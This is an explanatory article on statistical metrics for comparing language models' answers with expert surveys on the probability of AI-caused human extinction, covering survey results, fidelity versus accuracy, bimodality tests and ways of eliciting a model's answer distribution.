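# Metrics for comparing a language model's answers with expert surveys on AI risk

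## What is being compared

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, asked respondents for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity (the "extinction question"). More recently, researchers have begun to put survey questions to language models and compare their answers with people's. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) did this with 1,498 questions from US opinion polls. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) put the extinction question to 241 models. Such comparisons need a metric, a rule that turns two sets of answers into a number for how well they match, and the same model can score well on one metric and badly on another.

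Suppose 100 experts answer the extinction question, and 60 say 2% while 40 say 50%. The mean is 21.2% and the median is 2%. A language model that answers 21.2% matches the mean but is 19.2 percentage points away from the nearest expert's answer. A model that answers 2% matches the median and 60 of the experts, but its answer doesn't reflect the views of the other 40.

These 100 experts are the example panel. They form two camps, with answers that are similar within each camp and far from those of the other. Later sections compare the panel with four invented models, each with its own pattern of answers over many runs (a run is asking the model the question once).

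| Invented model | Answers to the extinction question |
|---|---|
| Average model | 21.2% in every run |
| Majority model | 2% in every run |
| Spread model | 2, 10, 18, 26, 34, 42 and 50%, equally often |
| Two-camp model | 2% in 60% of runs, 50% in the other 40% |

Treating the models as one average model is a simplification, but the models in Kauk's study did give similar answers. They clustered around 10% on a question where human answers ran from 0% to 100%. Kauk thinks the figure plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by the way developers align their models. If so, someone who asks several chatbots about AI risk will get similar answers even though experts disagree.

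### Describing a set of answers

A probability distribution lists the possible answers and the share of each. In the example panel's distribution, 60% of the experts answered 2% and 40% answered 50%. People often confuse the two kinds of percentage in this subject, the answers (2% and 50%) and the shares of experts who gave them (60% and 40%). The expert distribution is the spread of answers that different experts give to the same question. A model distribution is the spread of answers from either one model over many runs or a set of models, and the difference between these is important.

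Three quarters of the answers are at or below the 75th percentile, and half are at or below the 50th, which is the median. In the example panel, the 25th percentile is 2% and the 75th is 50%. Researchers often report the range between two percentiles. Kauk's "middle 90%" runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, which was 0% to 70% for the AI researchers.

The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. In the example panel, 60 answers lie 19.2 points from the mean and 40 lie 28.8 points from it, so the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 19.2² + 0.4 × 28.8²), or about 23.5 percentage points. Kauk computed 23.0 for the real researchers. The two figures are close even though the real answers are distributed differently, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so one cannot tell from the standard deviation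 alone whether answers fall into camps.

Log-odds are more useful than percentage points for comparing small probabilities. The difference between 1% and 2% is a doubling of the risk, while the difference between 50% and 51% hardly matters, yet both are one percentage point. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 2% has log-odds of about −3.9. On this scale, the step from 1% to 2% is 0.70 and the step from 50% to 51% is 0.04. The drawback is that answers of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log-odds, and some researchers answer 0%.

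Many survey questions ask respondents to rate a statement on a five-point scale (strongly disagree, disagree, neither, agree, strongly agree) rather than give a probability. The answers are ordered, but the steps between them have no fixed size, so the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may not be as large as the step from "neither" to "agree".

The spacing between answer options matters when researchers compare means. If the steps are numbered 1 to 5, a panel in which everyone says "agree" has the same mean, 4, as a panel in which half say "neither" and half say "strongly agree". If "strongly agree" is scored 6 instead, the divided panel has the higher mean, 4.5. If it is scored 4.5, the divided panel has the lower mean, 3.75. The comparison therefore depends on a number the researcher chose. Santurkar and colleagues used reasonable conventions to score their poll questions. They gave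 ordered options, such as "A great deal" down to "Not at all", consecutive whole numbers, the usual choice, which treats every step as equal. They gave a noncommittal last option such as "Neither" the average of the other numbers, and compared refusals separately.

### Disagreement, uncertainty and variation between runs

Three things can make a set of probabilities look spread out, and studies often let one stand in for another.

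Experts' answers differ partly because the experts hold different beliefs and partly because they answer inconsistently. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) presents a statistical framework for the judgments people make when they label data. It models what each person believes the right answer is separately from how reliably they express that belief. If an expert writes 5% today and 8% next month without having learned anything new, the change adds to the spread of answers but doesn't reflect a different point of view.

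For a yes-or-no event, a single probability expresses an expert's own uncertainty, and an expert who says 50% considers both outcomes equally likely. A panel of 100 experts who all say 50% has the same mean, 50%, as a panel of 100 in which half say 0% and half say 100%. The experts on the first panel agree that the outcome is uncertain, while those on the second are all certain and 50 of them are wrong.

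When a question is about a quantity, experts can state their uncertainty as percentiles. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), experts forecast the share of sales of recently approved US drugs that will come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040, and each gave a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. These percentiles describe each expert's own uncertainty, but the experts also disagreed with one another. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the top quarter gave median forecasts of 50% or more, and the bottom quarter gave 10% or less. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) pools all the experts' distributions into one curve. The width of such a curve reflects both individual uncertainty and disagreement among experts, and a reader cannot tell from the curve how much comes from each.

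Economists have worried for decades about inferring forecasters' uncertainty from the spread of their forecasts, because many economic surveys collect only single numbers. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1987) used a US survey that collected both single numbers and full probability distributions, and found that the spread of the single numbers tended to understate the forecasters' own uncertainty. *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction* (Rich and Tracy, 2017) followed individual respondents in the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters and found little co-movement between disagreement and uncertainty. Uncertainty was largely a lasting trait of the respondent, with some people consistently less sure than others, while disagreement varied over time. The paper concluded that disagreement is not a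 reliable proxy for uncertainty in forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to be a better one in forecasts of extinction risk.

In one LEAP result, a share of people was mistaken for a probability. The panel's experts predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, pick a "rapid" scenario as the best match for AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report first presented as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. A commenter under *Introducing LEAP* compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will take 55% of the vote is not a 55% chance of winning. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal showed how much such numbers can differ even for a careful respondent. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and who expects the panel to pick "rapid" with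 90% probability if progress is rapid and 20% probability if it is not, should put the chance of a "rapid" verdict at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. The institute corrected the wording but maintained that the error did not affect its main findings. titotal also raised a deeper problem that is harder to fix. If the report's writers mixed up the questions, respondents probably did too (one has said so), and then nobody knows what the 23% measures.

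Variation in models' answers is a third kind of spread, and it too has several sources. Kauk ran each model five times at each of its settings and asked it for a 90% interval around its estimate. The answers varied between models and between runs of the same model, and each answer also had a stated interval. By Kauk's reliability estimate, a little under half of the variance in single answers came from repeating the question to the same model at the same setting.

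Kauk therefore averaged the five runs, which is a sensible way to find a model's typical answer but hides any camps within its answers. If we average the two-camp model's answers five at a time, the most common set is two 50s and three 2s. The mean of that set is 21.2%, the same as the average model's answer.

Answers from models released in March 2026 or later differed less from one another than those from older models, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points compared with 5.5. But the newer models' stated intervals had higher upper ends. Closer agreement between models, combined with greater stated uncertainty from each, is roughly what one would expect from the economists' results.

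### Fidelity and accuracy

Comparing a model's answers with those of a panel of experts can test fidelity (whether the model's answers represent what the experts think) or accuracy (whether the model's answers are correct).

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) define a strict version of fidelity, called distributional pluralism, in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. For a given question and group of people, each answer should make up the same share of the model's output as it does of the group's answers. They use an example of two equally large groups to show why the group must be specified. In the example, 80% of people in one group and 20% in the other choose option A. A model that reverses these figures is badly wrong about both groups but still gets the overall total of 50% right. So a claim that a model "matches the experts" is incomplete unless it specifies which experts.

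Measuring accuracy requires comparing the model's answers with outcomes rather than with a group's answers. A common test is calibration, meaning that about 90% of the predictions a forecaster makes with 90% confidence should prove correct. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, found that researchers in language processing had been applying both standards to the same model outputs, often without saying which. They ask whether an even spread of probability over all the answers means that people find every answer plausible or that the user should not trust the prediction. The two-camp model raises the same question. It matches the example panel perfectly, but it is alarming as a forecaster because the same user might get 2% on Monday and 50% on Tuesday.

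The two aims can conflict, as a calculation with the example panel shows. The calculation scores a forecast by its squared error, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better.

| | Event does not occur | Event occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 21.2%, the panel's mean | 0.045 | 0.621 |
| Average error of the 100 experts | 0.100 | 0.676 |

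The mean does better than the experts do on average, by 0.055 whatever the outcome. This margin is the square of the panel's standard deviation (0.235 as a fraction), so averaging helps more when the experts disagree more. An answer that represents no expert's view can therefore be the better forecast, but a metric designed to measure fidelity would penalize it for the property that makes it useful.

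Pooling also improves accuracy in real data. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them experts in the relevant fields and others superforecasters, who had predicted accurately in earlier tournaments. On the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025, the median forecast beat the typical individual by roughly one standard deviation of accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

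Pooling forecasts does not correct an error that most of the group shares, though. The same participants forecast whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%, and it happened in July 2025. In the late summer of 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Independent checkers confirmed the proof by computer within a day, International Business Times reported in *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*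 (2026).

A model that had answered 80% in 2025 would have made a better forecast than one that had answered 10%, but only the 10% answer would have represented the LEAP panel faithfully. A single event is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are, because things with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten. Forecasters have also done well on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared median forecasts with benchmark results for that year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The clear miss was Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. On questions like these, closeness to experts is some evidence of accuracy, though how much depends on the question.

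Nobody can yet check forecasts of human extinction from AI against an outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether accuracy on short-run questions could instead show which forecasters to trust. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. On that evidence, a good short-run record gives little reason to prefer people who estimate a 2% risk over people who estimate 50%, or the reverse.

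## How expert opinion on AI risk is distributed

The example panel has two camps by design. Real experts could disagree just as widely without forming camps if most gave low estimates and progressively fewer gave higher ones. That distribution would be skewed, with one peak and a long tail on one side. On a skewed panel, unlike the example panel, some experts would give estimates of around 20%, so a model that answers 20% would agree with them.

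The published figures look skewed. None of the main surveys reports a test for two peaks in the experts' probabilities, and a single peak is enough to explain the commonly quoted numbers. Experts' general beliefs about AI do seem to form two clusters, but the evidence comes from 111 people and is based on which statements they agreed with, not on probabilities they gave.

### The 2023 survey

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the best source because of its size. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025) reports that 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues took part in October 2023. Of these, 1,321 answered the extinction question. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. In Kauk's analysis, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

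A mean three times the median is a sign of skew. One way to test whether it also requires a second peak is to fit a curve to some of the survey's figures and check whether it reproduces the others. The Beta distribution is a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. Its height at a probability p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1), where a and b set its shape. With a = 0.254 and b = 1.313, the curve matches the survey's mean of 16.2% and standard deviation of 23 points. It has a single peak at zero and falls all the way to 100%.

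The match used only the mean and the standard deviation, but the curve's median (4.6%) and 95th percentile (70%) are almost exactly the same as the survey's. The fit is worse in the middle, with about 39% of the curve above 10% but 47% of respondents answering 10% or more. Rounding probably explains part of that gap, since someone who thinks the risk is 8% may well write 10%.

The gap between the median of 5% and the mean of 16.2% isn't enough to show that experts fall into two camps. A second group can't be ruled out either, because a distribution with a modest bump at 50% could have much the same mean, median and percentiles as one with a single peak.

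The most suggestive evidence of a second group comes from a related question, which asks respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) compares every individual answer from the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The most notable change was in the share of respondents who put at least half of their probability on extremely bad outcomes, which rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

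We can't tell from the share alone whether that 9% of respondents form a peak, because their answers could cluster or thin out between 50% and 100%. The group also didn't keep growing at that pace. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 only one respondent in ten gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 25%. The mean probability for those outcomes fell from 14% to 9% between the two editions of the survey.

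### How the wording changes the answers

Grace and her colleagues wrote three versions of the extinction question and gave each respondent one at random. The figures below come from their preprint, except those in the last column, which come from the journal version.

| What the question asks about | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 | 47% |
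| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 41% |

Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability shouldn't be higher than that for AI advances in general. But the respondents' mean for loss of control was 3.2 percentage points higher. With random assignment and groups of this size, the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The mean for loss of control was also higher in 2022, at 20.5% compared with 15.7% for AI advances in general. Naming a specific mechanism seems to make the outcome feel more likely.

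The medians overstate the effect. The median for loss of control is double the median for AI advances in general, but the share of people answering 10% or more is only four percentage points higher. Because few people answer between 5% and 10%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% when that share rises from slightly under half to slightly over half.

Changing the format had a larger effect than any of these wording changes. When respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, they gave the extremely bad one 9% on average, and 38% of them gave it at least 10%. If anything, one would expect higher numbers here, because the question tells people to assume that very powerful AI exists. Having to leave room for four other outcomes probably lowers the answers, and it leaves fewer of them at the high end, where a second peak would be.

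Forecasts also depend on the severity of the event. The June 2026 results of the LEAP expert panel include two events with very different thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts also forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, with separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress.

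| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are medians, and the summary doesn't include the spread around them, so they can't show whether the LEAP experts form camps. They do suggest one way camps could arise. Two experts could both accept the figures for 2100 and ignore any scenario in between, but one might think rapid progress is 10% likely and the other 90%. The first should then give an overall probability of 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2%, or 2.8%, and the second should give 9.2%. A panel of such experts would agree on both conditional questions, but their overall probabilities would form two peaks because they disagree about the speed of AI progress.

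Some surveys ask what experts worry about most. In a University College London survey of AI researchers, 3% named existential risk as their main worry. This is compatible with the 2023 survey, in which half the respondents put the risk at 5% or more. Someone can think extinction is 10% likely and still worry more about disinformation, which they may regard as nearly certain. In the 2023 survey, 86% of those asked said that AI-made false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

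In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts each picked their top three concerns from a list of 24 risks. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was picked by 26.8% of them, and four other risks got between 21% and 24%. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. The study describes the result as dispersion rather than consensus. The risks are categories without an order, so the answers can't form peaks along a scale, and the study doesn't show whether the experts form two groups, five or none.

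### Who answers

The 2023 survey went to 18,459 working email addresses and 15% of the recipients took part, so the people who answered could differ a lot from those who didn't. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes worry about it. Other critics object to asking for a probability at all, arguing that AI researchers have no privileged knowledge of the future.

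Katja Grace responds in a *FAQ* about the survey's methods from AI Impacts, the research group behind it. She argues that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this kind, and that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Respondents were also offered $50, to attract people with no special interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable, but argues that even rough guesses are enough to refute the earlier claim that nobody working in AI was worried.

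The best part of the reply is a check on respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They have little reason to take a survey to promote a cause, and their median was also 5%. Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare respondents with non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People who took their first degree in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and their median was 10%, compared with 5% for people who took theirs in Europe or North America. This particular bias would therefore lower the survey's figures.

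All this is good support for the median but weaker support for the distribution's shape, because a small group can create a second peak without moving the median much. Suppose that 5% of all researchers think the risk is very high, and that they are twice as likely as everyone else to take the survey. They would then make up 9.5% of the respondents. That could turn a slight bulge in the distribution into a visible bump, and a check on the median wouldn't reveal it.

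AI Impacts ran a later edition of the survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The response rate fell to 10%, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. On the extinction question, the median was 10%, double the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%. With the three wordings pooled, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more and 26% answered 25% or more.

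The doubled median again overstates the change. With the three wordings pooled, about 47% of answers in 2023 were 10% or more, and that share rose by about four points in a little over a year. The pooled mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. The survey's researchers think that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues the survey uses to find participants.

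A survey of people who work on AI risk produced much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, mostly leaders in AI safety and related fields, gave their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. No one answered less than 5%, which was the median answer in the 2023 survey. The question covered any cause, not only AI, but that can't explain much of a gap this wide. The sample is skewed towards concern, because people who think the risk is negligible seldom work on it or get invited to such a summit.

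The summit's answers may form two groups. The most common range was 20–29%, with a second cluster above 50% that included nine people at 70% or more. But with only 59 answers, such clusters can easily arise by chance. A ten-point range expected to contain five people will often contain three or seven. The organizers did not report a test of whether the clusters could be due to chance.

The respondents also interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment fairly likely. Another didn't consider humanity disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans as we know them no longer existed. If half a panel estimates the chance of extinction and the other half estimates the chance of losing influence, their answers can form two peaks even though the two halves agree about what will happen.

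### Two views of AI

The most direct claim that experts form two groups comes from Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field surveyed 111 AI experts and concluded that they cluster into two worldviews. Experts in the first group see AI as a "controllable tool". They tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Experts in the second group see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

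The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The following are the groups' mean ratings for the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated.

| Group | Mean agreement that the risks are overstated |
|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | 1.57 |
| Academic researchers | 3.27 |
| Industry professionals | 3.57 |

Safety researchers' answers differ greatly from everyone else's. The mean answers of academics and industry professionals are close together, near the middle of the scale, where either a neutral group or a divided one could produce the same mean.

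Field found the clusters by calculating the correlation between each pair of statements and drawing a network of the links with a correlation of at least 0.25. The "tool" statements were linked to one another, and so were the "agent" statements. This shows that certain opinions go together, which is useful for testing whether a model's opinions go together in the same way. However, it doesn't show that the experts themselves divide into two groups. Height and weight are also correlated, but most people are somewhere in the middle rather than either tall and heavy or short and light.

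The correlations also allow for the possibility that many experts could hold views between the two groups. Agreement that artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about has a correlation of 0.33 with agreement that the risks are overstated, so one answer accounts for about 11% of the variance in the other. Field does not report grouping the respondents themselves or checking that two groups fit better than one or three, and both steps would be needed to show that the *experts* form two groups.

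The sample has limits that Field mostly acknowledges. About 10% of the people contacted replied, and only 87 of the 111 reached the last third of the survey. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge, where Field was also a fellow. Their mean scores on all nine statements are exact sevenths (1.57 is 11/7, for example), so the figures probably come from only seven people. If one of them had answered "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree", the mean of 1.57 would have been 2.14.

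### Pooling different populations

Mixing two kinds of experts in one sample can create two peaks if their answers differ enough. Two bell curves of equal size and width add up to a curve with two peaks only if their centers are more than two standard deviations apart. In Field's data, safety researchers and academics differ by 1.7 points on the statement about overstated risks, and the standard deviation in the whole sample is 1.19. If each group's answers are about that spread out, the centers are 1.4 standard deviations apart, so a survey with equal numbers of both would probably still have a single peak.

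The number of people from each group also matters. If the 59 summit attendees were added to the 1,321 researchers who answered the extinction question in 2023, they would make up 4% of the total and their answers would barely show. With equal numbers from both populations, the attendees' cluster at 20–29% might well be visible as a second peak. Neither mix is wrong, but the relative height of the two peaks would depend on how many people the researcher invited from each population.

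The same applies to the example panel. If the 60 experts who answer 2% are machine learning researchers and the 40 who answer 50% work on AI safety, then the 60–40 split reflects how many people the survey recruited from each group. A language model could reproduce that split perfectly without matching how common each view is among experts in general.

Recruitment can be much more selective than this. In 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI labs. Smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about half, and another, Neel Nanda, put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they aren't representative.

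### Testing for two peaks

A researcher who has the individual answers can test for a second peak instead of judging a chart by eye. J. A. and P. M. Hartigan published the most widely used test, the dip test, in 1985. It uses the cumulative distribution, a curve that shows the share of answers at or below each value. If a distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The test finds the curve of this shape that stays closest to the data's curve, and the dip is the largest vertical gap between the two.

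The example panel has a dip of 0.2. Its cumulative curve jumps from 0 to 0.6 at an answer of 2%, stays flat, and jumps from 0.6 to 1 at 50%. A one-peaked curve can jump only at its peak. If the peak is at 2%, the curve can match the first jump exactly but must pass through 50% without jumping. Its largest gap there is smallest if it crosses at 0.8, halfway up the step, which leaves a gap of 0.2 on either side. A peak at 50% would leave a larger gap, 0.3, at the 2% step.

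To test whether a dip is too large to be chance, researchers compare it with the dips of random samples of the same size from a flat distribution, the standard comparison because it has no pronounced peak. For 100 answers, only one such sample in twenty has a dip above about 0.047. The panel's dip of 0.2 is far larger. The largest possible dip is 0.25, which occurs when half the respondents give one answer and the other half give another.

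The bimodality coefficient is quicker to compute and much less trustworthy. It is

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis.

Skewness and kurtosis are both calculated from each answer's distance from the mean, in standard deviations. Skewness is the average of the cubes of these distances, and is large when one tail is longer than the other. Kurtosis is the average of their fourth powers, and is large when a few answers lie very far from the mean. A flat distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 1.8, so its score is 1/1.8 = 5/9 (about 0.556). By convention, a higher score suggests two peaks.

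The example panel scores 1, the highest possible value. But so does any panel with only two different answers, including one where 99 experts say 2% and one says 50%, which most people would call a consensus with one dissenter.

Skewed distributions cause a worse problem, because skewness raises the bimodality coefficient. For example, the Beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 19 has a mean of 5% and a single peak at zero, so it could describe a panel that thinks the risk is low. Its skewness is 1.72 and its kurtosis is 6.99, which gives a coefficient of (2.96 + 1) / 6.99 = 0.567, just above the threshold. The one-peaked curve that matches the 2023 survey's mean and standard deviation has a coefficient of 0.76. We should therefore expect a high coefficient on the extinction question even if experts are not divided into camps.

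The coefficient can also miss real peaks. Two equal bell curves with centers 2.5 standard deviations apart add up to a curve with two peaks, but its coefficient is only 0.44. For probabilities as lopsided as these, there is little reason to use the coefficient when the dip test is available. Neither test estimates how many experts are in each camp or what the camps believe. Finding that out requires fitting groups to the data.

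### Round numbers, zeros and log-odds

The dip test also has a weakness that is serious for this subject. The usual way of judging significance assumes that answers can take any value, but people asked for a probability nearly always give round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Each popular round number makes a jump in the cumulative curve, and a one-peaked curve can match only one of those jumps. By the same reasoning as for the example panel, the dip must be at least half the share of the second most popular answer.

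With 1,321 answers, a dip of about 0.013 is enough to be significant at the 5% level. So the test will detect more than one peak if two exact answers each have more than 2.6% of the respondents, or about 35 people. That is almost certainly the case here, because the 5th percentile of the answers was 0%, which means at least one person in twenty answered 0% or something that rounds to it, and 5% and 10% are also popular. An uncorrected dip test would find "camps" at 5% and 10%, made up of people who may all have the same vague idea of a smallish risk.

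Simulation is a reasonable way to account for rounding. An analyst can draw 1,321 answers from a one-peaked curve, round them the way respondents seem to round, and compute the dip statistic. Repeating this several thousand times shows how large a dip rounding alone produces, and the analyst can compare that with the dip in the real answers. The anonymized answers to the 2023 survey are public, so anyone could do this.

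One would also have to choose a scale, because converting percentages to log-odds can change the number of peaks. The new curve's height at a probability p is the old height times p(1 − p), which is close to zero near 0% and 100%. The Beta curve with a = 1 and b = 19 has its peak at 0% on the percentage scale and at 5% on the log-odds scale. For the curve that matches the 2023 survey, the peak moves from 0% to 16.2%. Both curves still have one peak, but the same answers now give a very different picture of where most experts are.

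Converting percentages to log-odds can change how many peaks a distribution has. A Beta curve with a and b both equal to 0.5 is U-shaped, with peaks at 0% and 100%, but in log-odds it has a single peak at 50%. The conversion can also turn one peak into two. If half of a panel gives answers around 0.01% and the other half around 1%, all the answers sit together at the left edge of a chart of percentages, but in log-odds the two groups are about as far apart as 1% and 50%.

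Grace and colleagues note that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median probability given for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The medians differ by less than three percentage points, but the experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'.

Two tight camps like those in the example panel remain two peaks on either scale. Answers of 0% are harder to handle, because a researcher must replace them with a small number to keep them on the log-odds scale. Replacing them with 0.1% puts them at −6.9, and replacing them with 0.0001% puts them at −13.8. In the 2023 survey, the replacement would move at least one respondent in twenty together, and a small enough number would create a separate peak that results only from the researcher's choice.

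It is also unclear what those respondents meant. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and notes that this doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean. But it greatly changes the shape of the distribution in log-odds. In one experiment from the same tournament, college graduates who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower than people asked in the usual way. If that effect holds for experts, which nobody has established, the position of the lowest answers depends mostly on how the researchers asked the question.

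## Where a model's answer distribution comes from

Researchers get an expert distribution by collecting one answer from each expert, but a language model has no single equivalent. They have to produce a distribution by choosing a method of questioning the model, and two methods can give completely different results for the same model.

Suppose a model answers 10% every time someone asks it the extinction question. When asked how the example panel's 100 experts answered, it correctly replies that 60 said 2% and 40 said 50%. Five methods of getting a distribution from this model give five different results.

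| Method | Result for this model |
|---|---|
| Read the probability the model gives to each answer option | Nearly everything on 10% |
| Ask the question many times | 10% in every run |
| Ask how the experts' answers are distributed | 60% at 2%, 40% at 50% |
| Ask it to answer as different kinds of expert | Depends on the experts in the prompts |
| Pool it with other models | A single 10% among the other models' answers |

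By the second method the model has no answer in common with the panel, and by the third it matches the panel perfectly. (Researchers can also work backwards from the reasons a model writes, which comes up later with rank correlations.)

### Reading the option probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. With a multiple-choice question, a researcher can skip the random pick and read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and so on. Santurkar and colleagues got their model distributions this way. They ignored all tokens that weren't options, set refusals aside and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%. So if a model gives "A" 30%, "B" 10% and tokens that aren't options the other 60%, its distribution is 75% A and 25%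 B.

The spread of probability across the options shows how varied the model's replies would be if it had to answer immediately with one letter. A researcher may compare this spread with the share of experts who choose each option to see whether the model's replies resemble those of a randomly chosen expert. It is not comparable with an expert's own uncertainty, since a model can put 99% probability on the option "50%", which itself expresses uncertainty.

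In models tuned to act as assistants, these probabilities tend to concentrate on one option. One tuned model in the study by Santurkar and colleagues gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. Lack of information about people is only part of the problem. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The probability of the "heads" token should have equaled the number in the prompt, but it was often far off. The models did much better when they wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the distribution directly.

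When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning usually determines which letter it writes, so the option probabilities don't capture any variation between one chain of reasoning and the next. The extinction question also requires a numerical answer, so a researcher has to invent options, such as "1% to 5%", that the experts never saw.

### Asking many times

The second method is to ask the model the question in several fresh conversations and count the answers. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) proposes ten runs per model, and Kauk used five. Five runs of the two-camp model would all give the same answer about 9% of the time, which would hide one camp. With ten runs this falls to 0.6%, but 35% of ten-run samples would still miss an answer that a model gives one time in ten.

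The spread also depends on a setting called the temperature, T. Before the random pick, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to total 100%. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% and another 10%. At a temperature of 1 the split stays at 90–10, at 0.5 it becomes 99–1, and at 1.5 it becomes 81–19. A researcher can therefore widen or narrow the distribution without changing the model, and expert surveys have no equivalent setting.

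Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, point out that repeated runs vary because of randomness in the output, while a survey's answers vary because people differ. The closest human equivalent is one expert answering the same question on several occasions, which surveys on AI risk rarely measure. Comparing the runs with the expert distribution is still fair for one purpose, which is to test whether a model's users, taken together, get the same range of answers they would get from experts.

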